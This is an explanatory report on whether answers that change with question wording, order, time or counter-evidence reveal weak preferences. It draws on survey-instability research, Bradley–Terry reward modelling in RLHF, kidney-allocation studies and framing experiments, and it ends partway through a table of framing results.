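# Do Unstable Answers Show a Weak Preference? Question Phrasing, Argument Order, Time to Think and Counter-Evidence

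## What is an elicited preference, and what makes one weak?

An elicited preference is one that a person reports, or shows by choosing, in answer to a question. Pollsters, doctors, economists and AI companies all collect elicited preferences, and all have the problem that people often answer differently when the question is worded or ordered differently, when they have more time to think, or when they have just heard the other side. A common conclusion is that a preference that changes so easily must be weak.

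Suppose a patient with lung cancer has to choose between surgery and radiation. A doctor explains that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period just after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The patient chooses surgery. The next day another doctor gives the same figures as deaths. Of the 100 surgical patients, 10 die during the operation or soon after, nobody dies during radiation, and so on. This time the patient chooses radiation. What should a computer system learning from these answers record? It has one answer in favor of each treatment, and could store a preference for surgery, a preference for radiation, a slight preference for one of them, a tie, or nothing.

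The patient is invented, but the figures come from a well-known experiment. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living (the survival frame) than when they gave the chance of dying (the mortality frame). *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% favoured radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. According to *Numbers do not add up* (2021), half the participants saw one frame and half saw the other, so nobody in the experiment reversed a choice. Because the two groups were similar but answered differently, we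 can fairly safely infer that some people would have switched, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

If 90 people in 100 survive, 10 die, so the two descriptions carry the same information and a consistent patient would choose the same treatment both times. The requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice is called description invariance. For Tversky and Kahneman, two descriptions are equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. The requirement applies even if that person never reflects. By the 1980s theorists had questioned or dropped several other principles of rational choice, but everyone accepted this one, and most theories assumed it without listing it as an axiom. People would satisfy it automatically if they translated every description into one standard form before choosing.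 Vision does something similar, in that a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people do not automatically translate descriptions this way when they make choices.

### How a question becomes an answer

A researcher can elicit a preference by offering a choice between two options, asking for a rating of each one, or asking a survey question with a fixed set of answers. All of these methods measure the preference indirectly. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps, and each step can vary.

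The respondent first interprets the question. Our patient has to decide whether the doctor is asking about getting through the next month or about living longest. The respondent then recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, perhaps a fear of dying on the operating table or the memory of an uncle's radiation therapy. The respondent weighs these and combines them into a judgment, by something like averaging. Finally, the respondent matches that judgment to one of the available answers, and may edit it to agree with earlier answers or to sound respectable.

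Retrieval matters most for the question of weakness. Nobody recalls everything they believe about an issue, so Tourangeau and Rasinski treated retrieval as a kind of sampling that favours whatever comes to mind most easily. Ease of recall depends on things like how recently and how often a person has thought of a belief, and how much the situation brings it to mind. Most of these aren't necessarily related to the belief's long-term strength. A patient may hold the same beliefs on Monday and Tuesday, but recall different ones each day and give opposite answers. So a stable attitude can produce unreliable answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected surveys to make this worse, because respondents have little interest in the questions and little time to answer.

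On the same account, someone with a well-formed view may retrieve a ready-made verdict ("I'm against it") without consulting the beliefs behind it. Someone who knows and cares little may find almost nothing to retrieve and put an answer together from cues in the situation. A changed answer can therefore come from a person with many relevant beliefs or from one with almost none, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

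Koriat and Adiv (2011) repeat an earlier observation that most attitudes are very stable in daily life, yet experimenters find them quite easy to change. Both can be true if experiments mostly change which considerations come to mind.

### RLHF and the Bradley–Terry model

AI developers elicit preferences in bulk, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, they collect human judgments about which outputs are better and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes, for example,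 training on problems whose answers a program can check.

Annotators, the people who give the judgments, usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Some interfaces let them grade the comparison on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In early work at Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but the developers still reduced each grade to A or B before training the reward model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what this loses with the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. We can't tell from those two choices which preference is stronger.

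Developers get some of that information back from how often people choose each option. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. The difference $r_A - r_B$ equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A is chosen, an identity that *Mind the Gap* (2026) derives from the model's assumptions. If 80% of choices go to A, the odds are four to one and the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 99% share gives about 4.60. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, since only the difference enters the formula. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the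 recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the Bradley–Terry model, "larger gaps make the preference more reliable" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so unreliable choices indicate a small gap between the options' scores. The lung-cancer patient has one recorded choice for surgery and one for radiation. If the reward model scores only the treatments, not the wording, the best fit to those two records is a gap of zero, or a tie. The formula itself therefore treats unstable choices as a sign of a weak preference. It also doesn't distinguish between sources of instability. The gap is 1.39 both for one annotator who picks A four times in five and for a group of five annotators in which one firmly picks B and the rest pick A.

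How far we can trust the number depends on how people made the choices behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, sometimes about ambiguous cases, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

### Senses of "weak"

The difference between two scores corresponds to one thing people mean by the strength of a preference. They also mean other things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing. A preference may be weak because:

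- the margin is small, so that the person favours A only slightly and would give it up for a small gain elsewhere;
- the matter has little importance to the person;
- the person has little certainty that the answer is the right one;
- the preference has little stability over time, and the same question next month would get a different answer;
- the preference has little resistance to argument, and a modest objection is enough to overturn it.

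Margin matters a great deal to a system that must act under uncertainty. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system choosing between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. To choose, the system needs to know how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, not just how the three outcomes rank.

In economics, a person "weakly prefers" A to B when they consider A at least as good as B. The term doesn't imply a small margin, so even someone who would give anything to live weakly prefers life to death. This report never uses "weak" in that sense.

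Psychologists study most of the list under the name of attitude strength. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, trace the accepted definition to 1995, which says that strength is what makes attitudes "durable and impactful", where a durable attitude is one that lasts over time and resists change. By this definition, an attitude that changes readily is to that extent weak, and no experiment could show otherwise. But this only covers changes in the attitude itself. On the four-step account, an answer can change while the attitude behind it stays the same, as may have happened when the patient's answer changed overnight. We would also need separate evidence to know whether the person cares about the matter, feels sure of it or has a large margin.

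A preference can be weak in some senses and strong in others. For example, a man has slightly preferred tea to coffee since he was twenty. He would switch if tea cost a few pence more, and he doesn't care much either way, so his preference is very weak in margin and importance. But he is completely sure of it, he will give the same answer next year, and no argument for coffee will change how tea tastes to him.

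Suppose a mother has one kidney to give and two children who need it. Few choices could matter more to her, but she may name the older child in the morning and the younger one at night, depending on whom she last sat with, and feel certain of neither answer. Her values may neither rank one child's claim above the other nor make the two exactly equal, in which case there may be no margin to measure. If she names each child about equally often, the Bradley–Terry model would give her the same difference of roughly zero as a person choosing between two identical envelopes.

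Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, argued that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several separate things. In one study they reviewed, people were more likely to say they would vote if their view on a policy was important to them or if they were certain of it, but only importance predicted who voted.

Statistical attempts to find a single factor behind attitude strength have given mixed results, partly because the results depend on the method. Visser used an exploratory technique to find which measures of people's views on capital punishment and abortion rise and fall together. Importance grouped with knowledge, and certainty with extremity. But when she tested directly whether importance and knowledge were a single factor, the model fitted badly, with errors of 0.37 and 0.39 on a measure where 0.06 or less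 is acceptable, while a two-factor model fitted well. In 2023, Petty and colleagues still thought it best to keep the attributes distinct, and noted that some persuasive messages move strong attitudes more than weak ones.

### The inference and what it assumes

The inference is that if a person chooses A over B, then chooses B over A after something irrelevant to the merits of either has changed, their preference between the two is weak.

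Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a "quantifiable weak preference", which is a margin of 1.10 in Bradley–Terry terms. They think this reading is often right when people construct a preference on the spot from considerations that are relevant to the choice.

The inference from unstable answers to a weak preference comes from random utility models, such as Bradley–Terry. In these models, each choice depends on the margin, which is the difference in utility between the two options, plus random noise drawn afresh each time. The noise reverses the choice only if it favors the less preferred option by more than the margin, so choices with small margins flip often and those with large margins rarely do. Under Bradley–Terry, a choice with a margin of 1.39 flips one time in five, and a choice with a margin of 0.41 flips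 two times in five. Flip rates are a sound way to compare margins if the noise is about the same size for every question. If one question produces twice as much noise as another, a margin twice as large will flip just as often. Flip rates therefore measure the margin relative to the noise, and there is no obvious reason to expect equal noise in a choice of hot drink and a choice between one's children.

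Ghafouri and colleagues add that random utility models do not distinguish this kind of weak preference from two other cases. The person may have no view at all, so there is no margin to infer from the varying answers. Or the answers may vary systematically with a feature that a model trained on them ought to ignore, such as the wording or the order of presentation.

Whether a changed answer shows a weak preference also depends on whether the thing that changed it was irrelevant. The choice between survival and mortality figures for the same operation is irrelevant by Tversky and Kahneman's test, since nearly anyone who compares them will agree that they describe one problem. Counter-evidence, however, can be relevant. A patient who switches to radiation after learning that the surgeon has a poor record has learned something about the options, so the switch shows a weak preference only in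 the sense of low resistance to argument, which may well be a virtue here. Time to think falls somewhere between, because an extra ten minutes doesn't change the options but does change how much of what the patient knows and cares about the answer reflects.

Random and systematic changes in answers should be treated differently, even when they produce the same totals. For example, two patients might each answer the lung-cancer question twenty times, ten times in each frame, and each choose surgery ten times. One patient's choices of surgery are scattered across both frames without any pattern, while the other chooses surgery every time the doctor talks about survival and never when the doctor talks about deaths. Both patients have a margin of zero when their answers are pooled.

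That is a reasonable estimate for the patient with scattered choices, and asking more often will improve it. The other patient's choices are perfectly predictable once we know the frame. If we fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the survival frame alone, the estimated margin for surgery would grow without limit, and fitting one to the mortality frame would do the same for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman were describing this second kind of change when they called people's departures from rational choice "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". The frame-bound patient's preference may still be weak, but the argument from random disturbances cannot establish that, because this patient's answers are not random.

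## How often do people change their answer when the question stays the same?

When researchers ask people the same two-option question twice, about a quarter give a different answer the second time. Any estimate of how much wording, order or time to think changes answers has to allow for this, because some people who answer a reworded question differently would have changed their answer anyway.

This rate, called response instability, is hard to measure. If people answer again months later, some may have learned something and really changed their minds, and others, perhaps the least stable, will have dropped out of the study. If they answer again after a minute, they may remember what they said. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, dealt with these problems by using a question too complicated to remember. Their respondents chose between two invented political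 candidates who differed in traits such as party, age and education, then usually chose between a few other pairs before seeing the original pair again. When Clayton and colleagues used the same design in earlier surveys, none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned a repeated question.

Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 50% would have. Jenke and King also examined a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, who reported their choice of candidate in two interviews a month apart. Between 11% and 33% changed their choice, depending on what the dropouts would have said. Some voters may have really changed their minds during that month, so this result is less comparable to the 23% than it seems.

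The modern figure of 23% probably includes some effect of position as well as random change. Jenke and King (2026) note in their *Supplementary Appendix* that the candidates usually appeared in reverse order the second time. A respondent who always clicked on the left-hand candidate would then count as having changed their answer.

The rate also depends on the question and on how much attention people pay to it. Almost nobody changed their answer about their own gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale, where moving by even one point counts as a change. People who spent two seconds choosing a candidate changed their answer about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. The rate fell steeply up to about ten seconds and then levelled off at 22%. Respondents who said they had been very preoccupied before the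 survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who had not been preoccupied at all, but even those who had not been preoccupied changed 21% of the time.

Random changes largely cancel out in group totals, because about as many people move from A to B as from B to A. They can't explain why support for radiation rose from 18% to 44% in the lung-cancer experiment, where each frame had its own group of participants. They matter much more when a study gives both versions of a question to the same people. If 30% of them switch, we shouldn't attribute all of those switches to the wording, since about 23% might have switched even if the same version had been asked twice.

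### What a flip rate of 23% can mean

Suppose a person chooses A with probability $p$ each time, and the first answer has no influence on the second. The person can change by answering A and then B, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or B and then A, which has the same probability. The chance of two different answers, the flip rate, is therefore

$$P(\text{flip}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Someone who chooses A half the time will change their answer 50% of the time when asked again, and someone who chooses A 90% of the time will change it 18% of the time. If 23% of answers change and everyone leans equally strongly towards one option or the other, each person gives their usual answer 87% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry margin of about 1.88.

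But a population would also produce the same 23% if 46% of people answered by coin toss and the other 54% never changed their answer, because half of the coin-tossers would change theirs. Everybody in the first population has a moderate preference, whereas in the second nearly half the people have none and the rest have one that random disturbance never overturns. Someone who sees only the 23% might call everybody's preference fairly weak, which would be wrong about everyone in the second population.

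Asking a third time doesn't help. The chance that a person gives the same answer all three times is $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, which simplifies to $1 - 3p(1-p)$. The flip rate has already fixed the average of $p(1-p)$, so in both populations 65.5% of people give the same answer three times. With a fourth asking, the chance of no change becomes

$$p^4 + (1-p)^4 = 1 - 4p(1-p) + 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

The last term differs between the populations. If everyone wavers a little, about 57% of people give the same answer all four times, compared with 60% if everyone is either a coin-tosser or someone who never changes. A researcher would need roughly 2,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting that gap. If the question is asked ten times, the shares are 24% and 54%, and the gap is much easier to detect.

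### No opinion, bad questions or conflicting opinions?

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that many people had no real view on the political issues that pollsters asked about, and picked an answer more or less at random. Such an answer is a non-attitude. Converse tested the idea on people who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If everyone with a real opinion keeps it, then anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This prediction held almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in power and housing, and fairly closely for the others.

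This result was impressive, but it rests on asking the question only three times. A person is as likely to answer A then B as B then A, provided that their $p$ stays the same. So among people who changed their answer, the order of the first two answers doesn't help predict which option they usually choose or what they will say next. A population in which everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time would pass Converse's test just as well as one in which some people answer at random.

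Other researchers blamed the questions. Achen argued in 1975 that people have stable opinions but struggle to match them to vague survey questions, and that the instability largely disappears after a statistical correction for measurement error. In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found that averaging people's answers to several questions on the same broad issue gave much more stable results than single answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, found the same pattern in an American study from the 1970s. The correlation between people's positions in 1972 and 1976 was 0.43 for single economic questions and 0.61 for an average of four. They pointed out, however, that averaging removes random variation whether it comes from a vague question or from a person who can't decide.

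Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew where the parties or candidates stood gave much more stable answers than people who didn't. Across six comparisons from American and British surveys, using averages of four questions, the correlation over time was 0.82 for people who placed the two sides correctly on every issue and 0.34 for people who did so on none. If the questions were mainly to blame, we would expect everyone's answers to be about equally unstable, so this is good evidence that much of the instability comes from the person. It isn't conclusive, because a question can be clear to someone who follows politics and vague to someone who doesn't. Freeder and colleagues also cite Hill and Kriesi, who used surveys with four rounds of interviews and found more support for unstable opinions than for measurement error.

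Jenke and King compared the traditional wording of four items from a major American election survey with the survey's own improved 2008 versions, which removed known faults such as asking two things at once. With the improved wording, instability rose slightly for two items and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But each experiment had only about 55 people per version, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. The stronger evidence is that Jenke and King found no sign that instability has fallen, even though survey researchers have spent decades improving their questions.

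In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assumed that most people have conflicting opinions on most political issues, holding reasons ("considerations") for favouring each side. They thought people answer from whichever considerations happen to come to mind, as in Tourangeau and Rasinski's account.

In May, one of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have had two sincere opinions and thought of one at a time. Neither answer sounds like the result of a non-attitude or a misunderstood question.

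Zaller and Feldman imagine a person for whom 80% of considerations favour the liberal side of an issue. If she answers with the first consideration that comes to mind, she gives the liberal answer 80% of the time, and by the formula she flips 32% of the time. If she thinks of three considerations and follows the majority, she gives the liberal answer about 90% of the time and flips 19% of the time. With five, she flips 11% of the time. The balance of her considerations is the same in all three cases, so her flip rate depends on how many she recalls as well as on how far she leans.

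To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman interviewed people by telephone twice, a month apart. People answered questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and also discussed each issue in their own words. Among those who discussed the issues immediately after answering, 87–96% of people whose remarks were all on one side gave the same answer both times, compared with 50–59% of people whose remarks were evenly split. Each evenly split group had only 7 to 11 people. Their remarks may also have been justifications of the answers they had just given. If so, anyone who changed sides would offer opposing reasons in the two interviews, whatever caused the change.

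Other respondents talked about the issue before they answered, which makes that problem less serious. The pattern was weaker among them but still there. Of those whose remarks were one-sided, 73–88% gave the same answer both times, compared with 54–63% of those whose remarks were evenly split. Conflicting remarks within a single interview predicted almost nothing. Zaller and Feldman concluded that people are often unaware of the conflict when they answer, as the teacher appeared to be.

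Jenke and King tried to rule out this explanation as a major cause by giving people the same reminder each time before asking the question, for instance about the value of young politicians. They argued that if people change their answers because different considerations come to mind, a constant reminder should make the answers more stable. It didn't, even in an experiment with 1,037 people. However, the reminder about age shifted choices by 11 percentage points the first time and hardly at all the second time, so it evidently didn't hold people's thoughts constant. A single reminder also leaves everything else they might think of free to vary. The result is evidence against the idea that one prominent consideration drives most of the changes, but only weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman's broader theory.

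### Are people's choices just random?

Jenke and King's own explanation is intrinsic human stochasticity, their term for randomness in a person that would remain even if the question were perfect and the person had a definite preference. The sampling of considerations could be one source of it. Another is probability matching, which psychologists have observed in many experiments. If option A is better than option B with probability 70%, someone who always picks A will be right 70% of the time. Someone who matches picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, and so is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

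In eight experiments, Jenke and King tried to remove any uncertainty about the preference itself. In a typical one, they told respondents there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was "better for you and the country", and that nothing else was known about the candidates. Respondents then voted for four offices. The best policy is to vote for A every time, but 45% of respondents voted less consistently. Across the eight experiments, this share ranged from 45% to 66% and averaged 50.5%. It remained high when the researchers first checked that respondents had understood the instructions.

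These results show that many people don't choose the better option every time, even when they know which one it is. They are less clear evidence that people choose at random. Most of the experiments asked for votes for four offices, and one asked people to divide ten votes between two candidates. A voter might split the votes on purpose, as a hedge, and would then make the same split if asked again. The 50.5% is also a share of people, not a flip rate. If everybody matched probabilities in the three-in-four experiment, each person would flip 37.5% of the time between any two offices, but 68% of people would split their four votes.

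About 20% of respondents still changed their answer when the two candidates differed on all six attributes. Under random utility models, people should almost stop changing their answers as the margin grows, so Jenke and King also infer that some instability has nothing to do with the strength of the preference. This doesn't follow, because two candidates can differ on every attribute and still be closely matched. A Democratic voter who likes older politicians may find it harder to choose between a young Democrat and an old Republican than between two old candidates from those parties. To find out whether large margins make people's answers stable, we need an estimate of the margin.

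### Who should get the kidney?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

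For the three easy cases in each study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time, which is hard to explain if every choice involves the same amount of randomness. For controversial cases, people changed their answers 10–18% of the time according to the paper's summary, although the averages for the cases that actually divided participants range from 10% to 14%. These percentages are similar to Jenke and King's 23%, but look smaller because they measure how often an answer differed from the person's usual one. A person who gives the usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers 24% of the time when asked twice. For a case with that average, allowing for differences between participants lowers the 24% to about 20%.

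Repeating the question this many times also lets us check the two imaginary populations. In one controversial case, 20 people always chose the same patient, 4 split their choices about evenly, and 31 were somewhere in between. If everyone wavered equally, fewer people would have chosen the same patient every time. And 20 of the people who did change gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time, which people tossing a coin would rarely do. At least for this choice, people ranged from completely consistent to nearly random, with no sharp division between those with a preference and those without.

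In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were much less stable when four features favoured each patient, even though the patients differed on every feature. Jenke and King's argument about the candidates misses this distinction between options that are evenly balanced and options that are alike.

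Both teams estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, then used those weights to calculate a margin for each pair of patients. Answers were less stable when the margin was smaller. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the correlation between margin and stability was 0.43 for the controversial cases, so margin accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in stability.

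Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated choices themselves, which risks circularity. Keswani and colleagues used only the other choices, but their method gives smaller weights to a person who answers erratically, so that person appears to find everything difficult. Boerstler and colleagues had removed that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each study avoids the other's main weakness and both found that unstable answers tend to come from close calls, the link is probably real. But the margin is far from the only thing that affects whether people change their answers.

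Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes. In the controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual choice. Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were slightly less stable where people took longer, which would make sense if close decisions take more thought. Jenke and King's hurried respondents gave unstable answers for a different reason, because two seconds is too short to read about two candidates.

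So far we have assumed that each person's tendency stays the same and only their answers vary. To see whether the tendency changes too, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of different people agreed only slightly less often, on 73–75% of pairs. Agreement was 88% for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error.

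Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide. But random answers would also produce a gap, because a model fitted to 60 erratic choices will be somewhat inaccurate even if the person's values never change. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change. Agreement between two sessions fell as the time between them grew, which shouldn't happen if answers vary only because of a constant amount of randomness. The correlation was weak (−0.12), so over two weeks the drift was small for most people.

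Instability of both kinds makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 participants who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models with 147 who were stable in both. A model trained on each person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, even a perfect model of their tendencies will be wrong about 13% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues say most surveys for AI ask each question only once. Developers who do this can't tell unavoidable error from a failure to learn what the person values.

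Some of the error seems to come from change over time. In three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the unstable group got worse the older the training session was. The more stable participants changed too, mostly by relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these people had worked out what mattered most to them or had just got tired.

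## How far does phrasing change answers, and why?

Unlike random changes, the effects of phrasing show up in group totals. In the best-known experiment on phrasing, two groups that read different descriptions of the same choice differed by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs for fighting it, and had to assume that the scientific estimates for both were exact. The first group, of 152 students, chose between:

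- Program A, under which "200 people will be saved"; and
- Program B, which has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

In this group, 72% chose A. The second group, of 155 students, chose between:

- Program C, under which "400 people will die"; and
- Program D, which has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

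Only 22% chose C, although A and C are the same program (if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die), and B and D are also the same. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the margin for the sure program was 0.94 when the options were described by lives saved (the gain frame) and −1.27 when they were described by deaths (the loss frame).

Later experiments kept finding the effect, though it was mostly smaller. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of the Many Labs project, which tested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. The framing effect had a Cohen's *d* of 0.60, which means the two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations. According to Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, that is like a rise from 36% to 64%. The Many Labs researchers reported every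 sample's result, so the figure can't be inflated by journals publishing only successful experiments. Kühberger also cites an analysis of more than 40 studies, in which 63% of people chose the sure program in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect about as large as in Many Labs.

Results from the Covid pandemic give no sign that the framing effect disappears when the subject matters to people. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) rewrote the problem to be about Covid restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The gap between the gain and loss frames was only about 5 points, which could easily be chance, but most of the 11 other results Gaines collected from that year showed an effect at least as large as the one in Many Labs. In Gaines's own survey,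 the gap was about 20 points among people who had lost a friend, relative or colleague to Covid and 6 points among those who hadn't, though the bereaved group was too small for a firm conclusion.

A gap between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would switch. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, gave the same people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Among those who passed a comprehension test, 71% chose the sure program in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% showed a framing effect. That is no more than the 23% who changed their answer when Jenke and King repeated an identical question. But the share choosing the sure program was 16 points lower in the loss frame, so the great majority of the changes must have been from the sure program to the gamble.

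### Ratings and moral judgments

The disease problem uses risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing is simpler because people judge just one thing, described in one of two ways. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) asked 364 people to rate a new medical treatment on a scale from 0 to 10. Some read that 85% of patients survive at least five years, and others that 15% die within five years. The "survive" group rated the treatment about 2.4 points higher.

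There is less evidence on the average size of attribute framing effects. Kühberger found only one relevant meta-analysis, which statistically combined 25 studies of food. Labels such as "80% lean" rather than "20% fat" greatly improved people's attitudes to a product (*d* = 0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (*d* = 0.05). The effect shrinks or disappears when people have tried the product themselves.

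Moral judgments change with phrasing too. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. It included choices that affect other people, such as the disease problem, but left out patients' choices about their own care. The average effect was 0.50 in experiments that gave each frame to a different group. The effect was 0.51 when lives were at stake and 0.43 when they weren't, a difference that could be chance.

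After a correction for unpublished studies, the average fell to 0.22, which by Kühberger's conversion is a gap of about 11 percentage points instead of 24. The correction adds imaginary studies, here 93, until the results of small studies scatter evenly around the average. Some correction is surely right, because McDonald and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance. But almost half of their results came from the original disease problem, for which Many Labs found an effect of 0.60 without publication bias. So 0.22 is probably too low for the disease problem, though it may be about right for less-studied moral questions.

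Many changes of wording aren't framing effects in this sense, because they draw attention to different reasons. For example, a pollster can describe aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. A person who supports the aid under one description and opposes it under the other hasn't violated description invariance. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers on framing, of which about 60% studied this kind of change and only about 20% studied equivalent descriptions.

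### Gains, losses and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and each additional life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point. The wording sets the reference point. When the options describe lives saved, people start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, but when the options describe deaths, they start from everyone being alive and see each death as a loss.

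Kühberger gives a standard formula for these values, with figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A gain of $x$ is worth $x^{0.88}$, and a loss of the same size is worth $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. If we ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the options in the gain frame are worth

$$v(200) \approx 106 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(600) \approx 93$$

so the sure program is better. In the loss frame they are worth

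$$v(-400) \approx -439 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{2}{3}\,v(-600) \approx -418$$

so the gamble is less bad. The number 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain, but it multiplies both options and so doesn't affect the choice. The reversal comes entirely from the exponent. On this account, a person who switches has one consistent way of valuing outcomes and applies it from two different starting points.

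Some evidence for reference points doesn't depend on language. Kühberger describes an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik, who trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Every outcome was a gain for birds that expected one pellet and a loss for birds that expected seven. The starlings showed a framing effect much like the one in humans.

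### What the descriptions leave out

In the disease problem, the description of the sure option, Program A, says that 200 people will live but leaves out the 400 who will die, whereas the description of the gamble gives both possible outcomes. In a 1995 study, Kühberger added what would happen to the other 400, and the framing effect disappeared. Prospect theory has trouble explaining this result because it doesn't specify how people treat an outcome that the description leaves out.

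Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd proposed in 1991, explains the effect differently. It says people reduce each option to a simple gist and choose between those. In the gain frame, the sure program becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will". People choose the sure program because only the gamble includes the possibility of saving nobody. In the loss frame, the options become "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will". People choose the gamble because only it includes the possibility that nobody dies. If the theory is right, the effect should disappear when the gamble's description omits the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies, and should grow when the description mentions only that outcome.

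DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults. Each person saw one of 18 combinations of descriptions and made four choices, about human lives, crops, an investment and animals. The table shows how often people chose the gamble under some of these combinations, with the wording adapted to the original problem's 600 lives.

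| Wording | Gain frame | Chose gamble | Loss frame | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved and 2/3 chance none saved | 24% | 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die and 2/3 chance 600 die | 48% |
| Only the "none" outcome of the gamble | 200 saved, or 2/3 chance none saved | 11% | 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die | 82% |
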